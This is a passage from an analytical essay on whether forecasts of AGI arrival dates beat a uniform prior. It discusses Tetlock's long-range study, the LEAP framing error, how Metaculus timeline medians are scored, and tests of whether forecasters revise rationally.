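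Alexander makes a similarly modest defense of AGI forecasts, arguing that they easily improve on no information because almost everyone thinks AI that can outdo people at everything is more likely to arrive in twenty years than in twenty seconds or twenty millennia. Beating a uniform prior over a single century is harder. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% for the olympiad had a better expected score than the uniform prior's 3% only if the true chance was below about 2.6%.

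## Whether success on short questions carries over to AGI

Forecasters have beaten a uniform prior on many, but not all, settled AI questions. This supports their AGI dates only if the same skill applies to AGI. In the earlier example, a forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. Suppose this forecast is right if the skill carries over, and a uniform prior over a century is right if it doesn't. The forecast then has the better expected score only if the skill has at least about an even chance of carrying over.

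Most scored forecasts looked only a short way ahead. The median horizon in Charles Dillon's Metaculus data was 77 days, and only the 2016 survey of researchers can be checked over as long as ten years. LEAP's experts are forecasting 24 years ahead. Long range is less of a problem for Metaculus, whose median for general AI was about four years away in mid-2026.

The settled questions also had clearer targets than AGI, such as a benchmark score, although even a score may not measure what people care about. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in the MMLU exam 57% of the time, a sign that its training data may have included the test. Someone who correctly forecast high MMLU scores may have been predicting the effect of leaked test questions as well as ability. Forecasters also have no earlier AGI to start from, whereas they can base a forecast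 of hydrogen's price on last year's price.

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues conclude that a forecaster could be well calibrated on whether AI will score above 90% on MMLU by a certain date, but badly calibrated on when it will match people's general abilities. They also note that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, that superforecasters don't know AI, and that there was no data for weighing one kind of expertise against the other. There is now a little data for short questions, where domain experts did better than superforecasters at predicting results on AI benchmarks. The review also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts, which Grace (2016) had corrected in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. It gives good reasons to expect forecasters to be somewhat less skilled on AGI than on short questions, but doesn't measure the difference.

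### Forecasts over twenty-five years

The best measurement comes from politics. In 2022, Philip Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which had just come due. Their paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, also disputes the common belief that Tetlock's earlier research showed political experts do no better than dart-throwing chimps.

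Participants gave the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also did this for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The table gives Brier scores averaged over all three ranges, and lower scores are better. The hindsight baseline always sets the probability to the share of events that happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

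| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| Happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists in the topic | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other participants | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Hindsight baseline | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |
| Added error per extra year of range | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Both groups beat the hindsight baseline on both topics, so some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. Specialists had an advantage only on nuclear weapons, and accuracy also fell more slowly on that topic. Two topics are too few to establish a pattern, but if the same held for AI, the domain experts' lead on benchmarks would be a mildly good sign for their longer forecasts.

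The study was also small and rushed. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Only three countries on the nuclear list changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance of predicting them.

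Nearly all of the specialists' 0.023 lead on nuclear weapons came from knowing which countries were risky, and very little came from better calibration. This is a skill at comparing many cases, but AGI is a single case. An AGI forecaster has to judge how likely the event is in each period, and the specialists were barely better than everyone else at that.

Older technology forecasts are more like AGI forecasts but harder to learn from. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past exercises for Open Philanthropy and found that predictions were often too vague to be judged. The facts needed to check even precise predictions could be hard to find, and very few studies showed what made some forecasts better than others. Fye and colleagues (2013) nevertheless concluded that long-term forecasts succeed less often than random guesses, but this result depends on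 what counts as a random guess, as it would for AGI forecasts.

### Do accurate forecasters agree about the long run?

Accurate forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not tend to share one view of the distant future. If they had, that would be some reason to adopt it. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with the risks they saw by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

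The result gives no reason to prefer either the participants who worried most about AI or those who worried least. It is weaker evidence about whether skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so any correlation with skill would have been hard to detect. The result also relates short-run accuracy to participants' beliefs rather than to their long-run accuracy, which nobody can measure yet.

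Tetlock and colleagues had the same difficulty with forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years and the other participants gave it 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists have the better score so far. But for the century to 2097, the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so trusting the more accurate group would hardly change the long-run estimate.

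The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A uniform prior over the century from 2022 gives about 8%. The superforecasters will score three bits worse than the prior if Bostrom affirms it and 0.1 bits better if he doesn't. The experts will score about the same as the prior either way, so this question can't show whether their forecasts are more informative than the prior.

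### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer far more questions than people, and on short questions they are now about as accurate as the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. A system can appear on the main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison extrapolates from those answers.

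Nobody seems to have tested AI systems on forecasts decades ahead. In November 2026, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten described the study by Tetlock and colleagues as the one bright spot in long-range research, and that study covers only humans. The ideal experiment would remove everything an AI knows about recent history and then ask it to forecast that period. People already ask AI forecasters about the distant future. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one system spent five minutes on whether Americans will catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040 and gave it a 7% chance. The system's excellent record on short questions doesn't prove that it can forecast that far ahead.

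AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. That is still about ten times the chance that a uniform prior over a century gives to any half-year. Some forecasting experts regard the repeated misses as one big error, because AI abilities rise together, and expect forecasters to do better in future. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a historical frequency and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI, where bolder reasoning from scaling laws has done better. If they are right, skill at ordinary questions doesn't fully carry over even to short questions about AI.

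### How wording moves the answers

A forecaster's skill helps little if the answer depends mainly on the question's wording. The clearest example is the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents forecast HLMI for 2047 but "full automation of labor" for 2116, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

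Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about labour, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

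The two answers fall on opposite sides of a uniform prior. A uniform prior over the century after the survey gives a 24% chance by 2047, about half of what respondents gave HLMI. It gives 14% by 2037, while respondents gave full automation only a 10% chance by then. So whether researchers expect AGI sooner than a uniform prior implies depends on which question we use. Adamczewski recommends combining the two sets of answers into a single forecast, which at least avoids picking whichever is more convenient.

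The 2023 respondents also expected AI to need 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Yet they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than human workers by 2047, three years earlier. These answers suggest that people didn't work out their HLMI dates from the tasks that HLMI would require, though the answers don't strictly contradict each other, because human workers hadn't solved those problems either. If so, the respondents' record on the tasks is weaker evidence about the HLMI date than it otherwise would be.

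Part of the difference between asking for years and asking for probabilities may come from how people add up risk over time. If an event has the same chance each year and a 10% chance within five years, its chance within 25 years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 = 41\%$$

Tetlock and colleagues found that people who put the five-year risk at 10% or more mostly gave lower risks for 10 and 25 years than this formula implies. Respondents who do the same with AGI will give too low a probability of its arrival by distant years, which makes their median date later. In Grace's surveys, people asked for probabilities gave answers that implied later dates than those of people asked for years, though nobody knows which group was more accurate.

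### The LEAP framing error

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict what share of panelists would choose each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It first misreported the predicted 23% share for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a pollster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

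Suppose a panelist really does think that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The expected share is

$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% = 36\%$$

This is the best answer under the institute's scoring, which uses squared error. If the scoring used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. A panelist who misread the question would answer 23%. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later admitted misreading it this way. Even after the institute's correction, nobody can tell which question each panelist was answering.

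Panelists also disagreed about what the scenarios described. Bouchard thought the slow one amounted to "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", while one of the report's authors said that some panelists believed AI had already reached it. Panelists who disagree this much about current AI can give the same percentage and mean quite different things by it.

LEAP's AGI question doesn't have the same fault, because forecasters give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. But *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the target in two ways. The main text compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote requires AI to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which sounds harder.

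### When the target shifts

A forecast can still be informative if people later judge it by a different standard. Take the forecast that gives each of the next twenty years 4% and each of the following eighty 0.25%. If its probabilities are right, it beats a century-long uniform prior by 1.2 bits on average. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that people will have changed their idea of AGI so much by then that the forecast says nothing about the new target, for which the uniform prior is right. The true chance of arrival within twenty years falls from 80% to

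$$0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 62\%$$

and the forecast's expected lead falls to about 0.5 bits. More than half of the information has gone, but the forecast is still the better one. It falls behind only if the chance of such a change is above 50%.

The standard for AGI may change in response to progress in AI, although the calculation assumes that the two are independent. The Decoder mentions the "AI effect", which the computer scientist Larry Tesler described as the habit of reserving the word "AI" for whatever computers can't do yet. If people raise the standard for AGI every time AI gets near it, a forecaster could be right about everything AI systems will do and still give a date that is decades too early. This problem can affect a panel that votes on whether AGI exists, but not a question with fixed written criteria.

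Tests with fixed criteria may stop measuring what people care about. Some AI researchers say that AGI isn't a single threshold, because AI can be expert at programming and still fail at simple physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues reply that the threshold is clear if AGI has to do every task. That is true, but the date then depends on the last task AI masters, and a forecasting record on tasks AI has already mastered may be a poor guide to that date.

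Forecasts can also affect when AGI arrives. Moore's law began as an observation, but chip makers then adopted it as a target and planned their investments around it. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasts of AGI arriving soon may likewise attract money and talent that bring it closer, or prompt regulation that delays it.

### Scoring a forecast before the event

Although AGI hasn't arrived, we can already score part of an AGI forecast. The probability $f(T)$ that a forecast gives to arrival in year $T$ is the chance $S(T)$ that AGI hasn't arrived before then, multiplied by the hazard $h(T)$. The log score at arrival therefore splits into two parts:

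$$\log_2 f(T) = \log_2 S(T) + \log_2 h(T)$$

Every year without AGI settles a little more of the first part, and until AGI arrives, the best score goes to the forecast that gave the lowest probability of its arriving by now. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a date that has now passed has lost one bit, because $\log_2 0.5 = -1$. A uniform prior over a hundred years has lost only 0.04 bits after three years, because it still has 97% of its probability left.

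The second part of the score can reverse this. A bold forecaster might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first three years, 40% in the next seventeen and 10% in the eighty after that, spread evenly within each period.

| AGI arrives in | Forecast | Cost of the wait | Log of the hazard | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | Bold forecast | −1.00 | −4.41 | −5.41 |
| Year 4 | Uniform prior | −0.04 | −6.60 | −6.64 |
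| Year 50 | Bold forecast | −3.97 | −5.67 | −9.64 |
| Year 50 | Uniform prior | −0.97 | −5.67 | −6.64 |

After three years without AGI, the bold forecaster is almost one bit behind, but will finish 1.2 bits ahead if AGI arrives in the fourth year. If AGI takes fifty years, the bold forecaster will finish three bits behind.

Tetlock and colleagues did a similar exercise with their forecasts of nuclear war over 10 and 25 years. No war happened, so the specialists, who thought it less likely, lead by about 0.17 bits on average. If one had happened between 1997 and 2007, they would have trailed by about 0.84 bits. Tetlock and colleagues say that, as a matter of logic, a sudden event will always hurt the score of the group that thought it less likely, however good its record was until then.

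### Metaculus and weakly general AI

The best question for applying this method is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), because the community's 2023 median date, January 2026, has already passed. Metaculus still listed the question as open in mid-2026. It is one of the two Metaculus questions that started the argument between Mukobi and Raveh.

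The 2023 forecast's score has therefore fallen by one bit, while the score of a uniform prior over the hundred years from 2023 had fallen by only 0.04 bits by January 2026. This difference of about one bit means that someone who thought in 2023 that the forecast and the prior were equally likely to be right should now, on this result alone, favour the prior by about two to one. This is weak evidence, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sees half of such medians pass without the event.

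The results on this question favor Raveh so far, if chance means a uniform prior. But the 2023 forecast will score better than that prior if the event happens in any year to which it gave more than 1%. If it gave 2027 a 5% chance and the event happens then, its score will be 2.3 bits better. It would also score better than the community's early 2020 forecast, which had a median of 2050 and so gave an average of 1.7% to each year up to then. The 2020 forecast has the better score so far only because it gave the event a lower probability of having happened by now.

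Later forecasts have had less time to be proved wrong. In August 2025, Metaculus gave a median of April 2027 and a lower quartile of 9 January 2026. That date has also passed without AGI, a penalty of 0.4 bits, though a well-calibrated forecaster should expect the lower quartile to pass this way three times out of four.

The criteria may explain part of the delay. AI that wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad can surely handle SAT mathematics, but the criteria also require the same system to explore Montezuma's Revenge and pass a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs. Metaculus had a separate question about when the contest would award that medal, and resolved it as "Ambiguous". Some of the lost bit may therefore reflect a lack of interest in running these tests rather than a lack of AI capability. But forecasters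 could read the criteria in 2023, so they should have allowed for that.

Partial scores will take much longer to become informative about AGI, and how long depends on the forecast. If the first general AI system hasn't arrived by October 2036, the mid-2026 Metaculus forecast will have lost two bits and a century-long uniform prior 0.16. LEAP's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. If it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, they will have lost 0.32 bits and the prior 0.21, so their scores will barely differ after thirteen years.

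## Whether the revisions look like learning

We won't have informative scores for AGI forecasts for years, but we can examine how forecasters revise their forecasts without knowing when AGI will arrive. People who use evidence well don't expect their probability of an event to rise or fall on average. If they expect to give AGI by 2035 a higher probability next year than they do now, they already have a reason to raise it.

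This rule is about the average revision, not the likeliest one. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains the difference with an example about AI catastrophe, and the same numbers work for a date. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that next year's AI models will be impressive. If they are, the forecaster will give AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, and if not, 10%. Today's probability should be

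$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 42\%$$

The forecaster will probably raise the forecast by 8 points next year, but has a one-in-five chance of lowering it by 32, so the expected change is zero. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure of revising upwards without having made a mistake.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test based on this rule that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. They define the movement of a probability $\pi$ as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who revises correctly, the two are linked:

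$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2\right] = E\bigl[\pi_0(1-\pi_0)-\pi_T(1-\pi_T)\bigr]$$

The left side is expected movement and the right side is the expected reduction in uncertainty. In the example, expected movement is $0.8 \times 0.08^2 + 0.2 \times 0.32^2 = 0.0256$. Uncertainty starts at $0.42 \times 0.58 = 0.2436$ and falls to an average of $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.09 = 0.218$, a reduction that is also 0.0256.

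People's forecasts move too much for what they learn when they overreact to evidence, and too little when they underreact. Augenblick and Rabin studied 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 world events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved about 20% too much. On a large sports betting market, movement and the reduction in uncertainty were nearly equal.

### The test on Metaculus

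Vasco Grilo, who compared Metaculus's Brier scores across topics in March 2023, also ran this test on the community prediction for 199 AI questions, using only the second half of each question's life. Average movement was 0.0219 and the average reduction in uncertainty was 0.0144, so the forecasts moved about 50% too much. But when Grilo tested the questions one by one, the average p-value (the chance of a gap at least that large if forecasters revise correctly) was 0.41. Grilo concluded that the data couldn't rule out correct revision.

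An average of p-values is hard to interpret, because many weak results in the same direction can add up to a strong one. We can roughly combine the results using Grilo's average z-score, which measures the gap in standard errors. It was 0.105. If the questions were unrelated, the combined score would be $0.105 \times \sqrt{199} \approx 1.5$, for a p-value of about 0.14, so Grilo's conclusion holds up.

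However, the test had little chance of finding a problem. A question that starts at 50% and resolves should produce 0.25 of movement on average, so Grilo's 199 half-histories contain about as much movement as 17 such questions. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who treat every piece of evidence as 20% stronger than it is, and the test detected them 10% of the time with ten questions, 23% with thirty and 62% with a hundred. This version of the test also doesn't work for questions about numbers or dates, and Grilo's set seems to have included some, since only 33 of its 50 resolved questions were yes-or-no.

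Some odd behaviour passes the test easily. People who never change their forecasts pass until the question resolves, because their forecasts show no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. One reader of Carlsmith's essay worked out that a good forecaster at 20% has less than a 0.5% chance of going up to 30% and back ten times. Those twenty changes add up to only 0.2 of movement, close to the 0.16 we should expect from anyone who starts at 20%.

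The test is worst at detecting a bad starting point, which is the flaw critics of AGI forecasts mainly suspect. In another simulation, forecasters started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, then used all later evidence correctly. Even with a hundred questions, the test detected the error only 6% of the time, about as often as it gives a false alarm. Checking whether the average revision was zero detected it 52% of the time. That check would suit AGI forecasts better, but it needs many unrelated questions, and all AGI dates concern the same event.

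### Why the Metaculus date jumps around

The rule about revisions applies to probabilities, and a median date can break it even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that current methods will produce AGI in 2035, and that otherwise it will arrive in 2080. The median is 2080. If next year's research will show which date is right, the median has a 40% chance of moving to 2035 and a 60% chance of staying at 2080. The forecaster should therefore expect it to move 18 years earlier on average, to 2062, yet has no reason to change it today. This makes medians that keep getting earlier weaker evidence of bad forecasting than probabilities that keep rising.

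The mean date follows the rule, but it can be extremely volatile. Moving a tenth of a percentage point of probability from 2040 to the year 10,000 makes the mean eight years later. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, unless we know how uncertain a forecaster was, any series of mean forecasts, however erratic, could be likely for someone who revises correctly.

If we do know, we can work out how much the forecast should move. The squared changes in the mean date, added up until AGI arrives, should on average equal the variance of the original forecast. For a uniform prior over a hundred years, that variance is $100^2/12 \approx 833$, which is about the total from 33 five-year moves.

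Large moves in both directions are therefore normal for a forecast this uncertain. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed some credit for having implied that the Metaculus date would soon move earlier again. A Metaculus user replied that anyone could have predicted that, and gave an 80% chance that the median for general AI would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years and an 85% chance that it would also move five years later. Both moves happened quickly. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 later. The median for weakly general AI had already gone from 2032 in late 2020 to 2047 in October 2021 and back to 2036 by the spring of 2022.

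The squared changes between the published medians for general AI from 2020 to mid-2026 add up to roughly 800, and more than half of that comes from a single fall in 2022, from 2057 to 2036. Someone with a uniform prior over a century should expect a total of 833 by the time AGI arrives. AGI hasn't arrived yet, so 800 looks a little high. But these are medians rather than means, and the Metaculus forecast probably had a larger variance than the uniform prior. The 1.7% probability that it put beyond 2199 in early 2025 contributes more than 400 to the variance by itself. We therefore can't say that the date has moved too much.

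The user who predicted the volatility didn't think Metaculus users revised perfectly, and expected the median to move in some predictable ways. Nearly all Metaculus users are unpaid, and only 601 had earned more than 1,000 points, which takes very little forecasting. Many leave old forecasts standing, so the median can lag behind the news and drift towards where it should already be, even if everyone who returns to the question revises sensibly.

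### Slow correction or large surprises

There are two main explanations for why forecast dates for AGI have moved so much earlier since 2020. The less flattering one is that forecasters started with dates that were too late and corrected them too slowly, so anyone could have predicted the direction of the next revision. 80,000 Hours gives an example from the surveys of AI researchers. In 2022, the researchers didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they moved the date to 2025, which was still too late, because AI could perhaps do it already and definitely could by 2024.

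*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AGI forecasters do the same, they will move their dates back and forth over minor news and adjust them too slowly after major news such as the release of ChatGPT.

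The other explanation is that a few large surprises moved everyone at once. That could happen to excellent forecasters, but only so often. As Carlsmith points out, the chance that a probability will ever double is at most 50%, and the chance that it will grow tenfold is at most 10%. The Metaculus median for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to October 2031 in 2023. A uniform prior over the century from 2021, which has the same starting median, gives an 11% chance of AGI by October 2031. Someone who held that prior should have given at most a 22% chance to ever reaching 50% for the same date. So the revision would have been surprising, but not enough to show that the forecaster had made a mistake.

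Forecasters can also make many revisions in the same direction without being slow to respond to evidence. Suppose someone thinks that AI progress has a 10% chance of stalling in each of the next five years, and that AGI will arrive by 2035 if progress doesn't stall and later if it does. Their forecast for AGI by 2035 is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. Each year without a stall correctly raises it, to 66%, 73%, 81%, 90% and finally 100%. There is a 59% chance that they will make all five increases and no decrease.

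Uncertainty about a trend has a similar effect. If a forecaster chooses a forecast midway between an old trend and a new one, as Todd did early in 2025, and the new trend continues, the forecaster will revise in the same direction several times and look slow in hindsight. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay noted that economists have discussed the same pattern in market forecasts of interest rates.

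The revisions since 2023 are hard to reconcile with simple, slow correction. At the start of 2025, extrapolating from earlier revisions would have suggested that the Metaculus date would keep getting earlier, but 80,000 Hours reports that it moved later by two years between February 2025 and February 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks named forecasters who have published at least two dates. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, only Todd did so, while several others moved theirs later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. These reversals are clear enough, even though the post had to treat somewhat different definitions of AGI as equivalent and round the forecasts to four points in time.

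The surveys of AI researchers fit slow correction better, because all three revisions to the HLMI date were towards earlier years. But if each direction were equally likely, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time. Large surprises probably explain most of the total movement, since so much of it happened in 2022 and 2023. Slow correction better explains forecasts like the one about Python, which were still too late after researchers revised them.

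### How independent the revisions are

Sarma and colleagues point to agreement between methods, which counts for more if the methods respond to separate evidence. Suppose each of three methods is twice as likely to give an earlier date if AGI is nearer than people thought than if it isn't. Three earlier dates then multiply the odds that AGI is nearer by eight if the methods use separate evidence, but only double them if the methods all respond to the same news.

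The surveys and forecasting platforms seem closer to the second case. 80,000 Hours says that AI researchers were "just as surprised as everyone else" by ChatGPT. Forecasters also respond to one another. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* treats other people's revisions as a sign of how its author's own forecast may soon change, and therefore as a reason to change it now. This is sensible if the other forecasters know something, but anyone who then treats all the forecasts as independent counts some of the evidence more than once.

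Shared excitement can also bring in new forecasters. In the spring of 2022, as the Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved six years earlier, the number of people forecasting it rose from 284 to 354 in about a month. If all 70 newcomers had given early dates and nobody else had changed their mind, the median would have moved to about the 38th percentile of the existing forecasters' dates. Some readers at the time suspected that new research papers, and the alarm about them online, had attracted the newcomers. The publicly available data weren't enough to determine how much of the change came from the newcomers.

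Models based on computing power are more independent, because their revisions can come from measurements. Sarma and colleagues report that updating such models with newer trend data moves their central estimates from about 2040 to about 2030. But if early forecasts attract investment in data centres, computing power grows faster and the next version of the model gives an even earlier date. That date may well be right, because AGI would be nearer, but it doesn't independently confirm the old one. Forecasters who understood this effect would have allowed for it from the start.

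### What a reader can infer from a revision

When a published date moves, stated opinion has changed, though on Metaculus this may be because different people are forecasting. If the move is large and other groups made it too, as in 2022 and 2023, the evidence has probably changed as well. A move of two or three years on Metaculus alone is a much weaker sign of new evidence, because newcomers or stale forecasts could have caused it.

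Revising a probability improves its expected Brier score if and only if the new probability is closer to the true chance than the old one was. A forecaster who moves in the right direction can therefore still do worse by overshooting by too much. Someone who raised their probability of AGI by October 2031 from 11% to 50% improved their forecast only if the true chance was above about 30%.

Readers can judge only indirectly whether a revision reflects learning, by looking at what caused it. A new measurement of how fast algorithms are improving is a better reason to change a date than an impressive demonstration, because other people can check the measurement and work out how much it should matter. A revision is also more credible if the same forecasters' earlier revisions brought them closer to the truth on questions that have since resolved. On the 33 yes-or-no AI questions that Grilo scored,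 forecasts with more excess movement tended to be less accurate (a correlation of 0.36, with a p-value of 0.04). Hard questions may cause both more changes of mind and worse scores, but the result gives no support to the idea that forecasters who revise a lot must be learning a lot.
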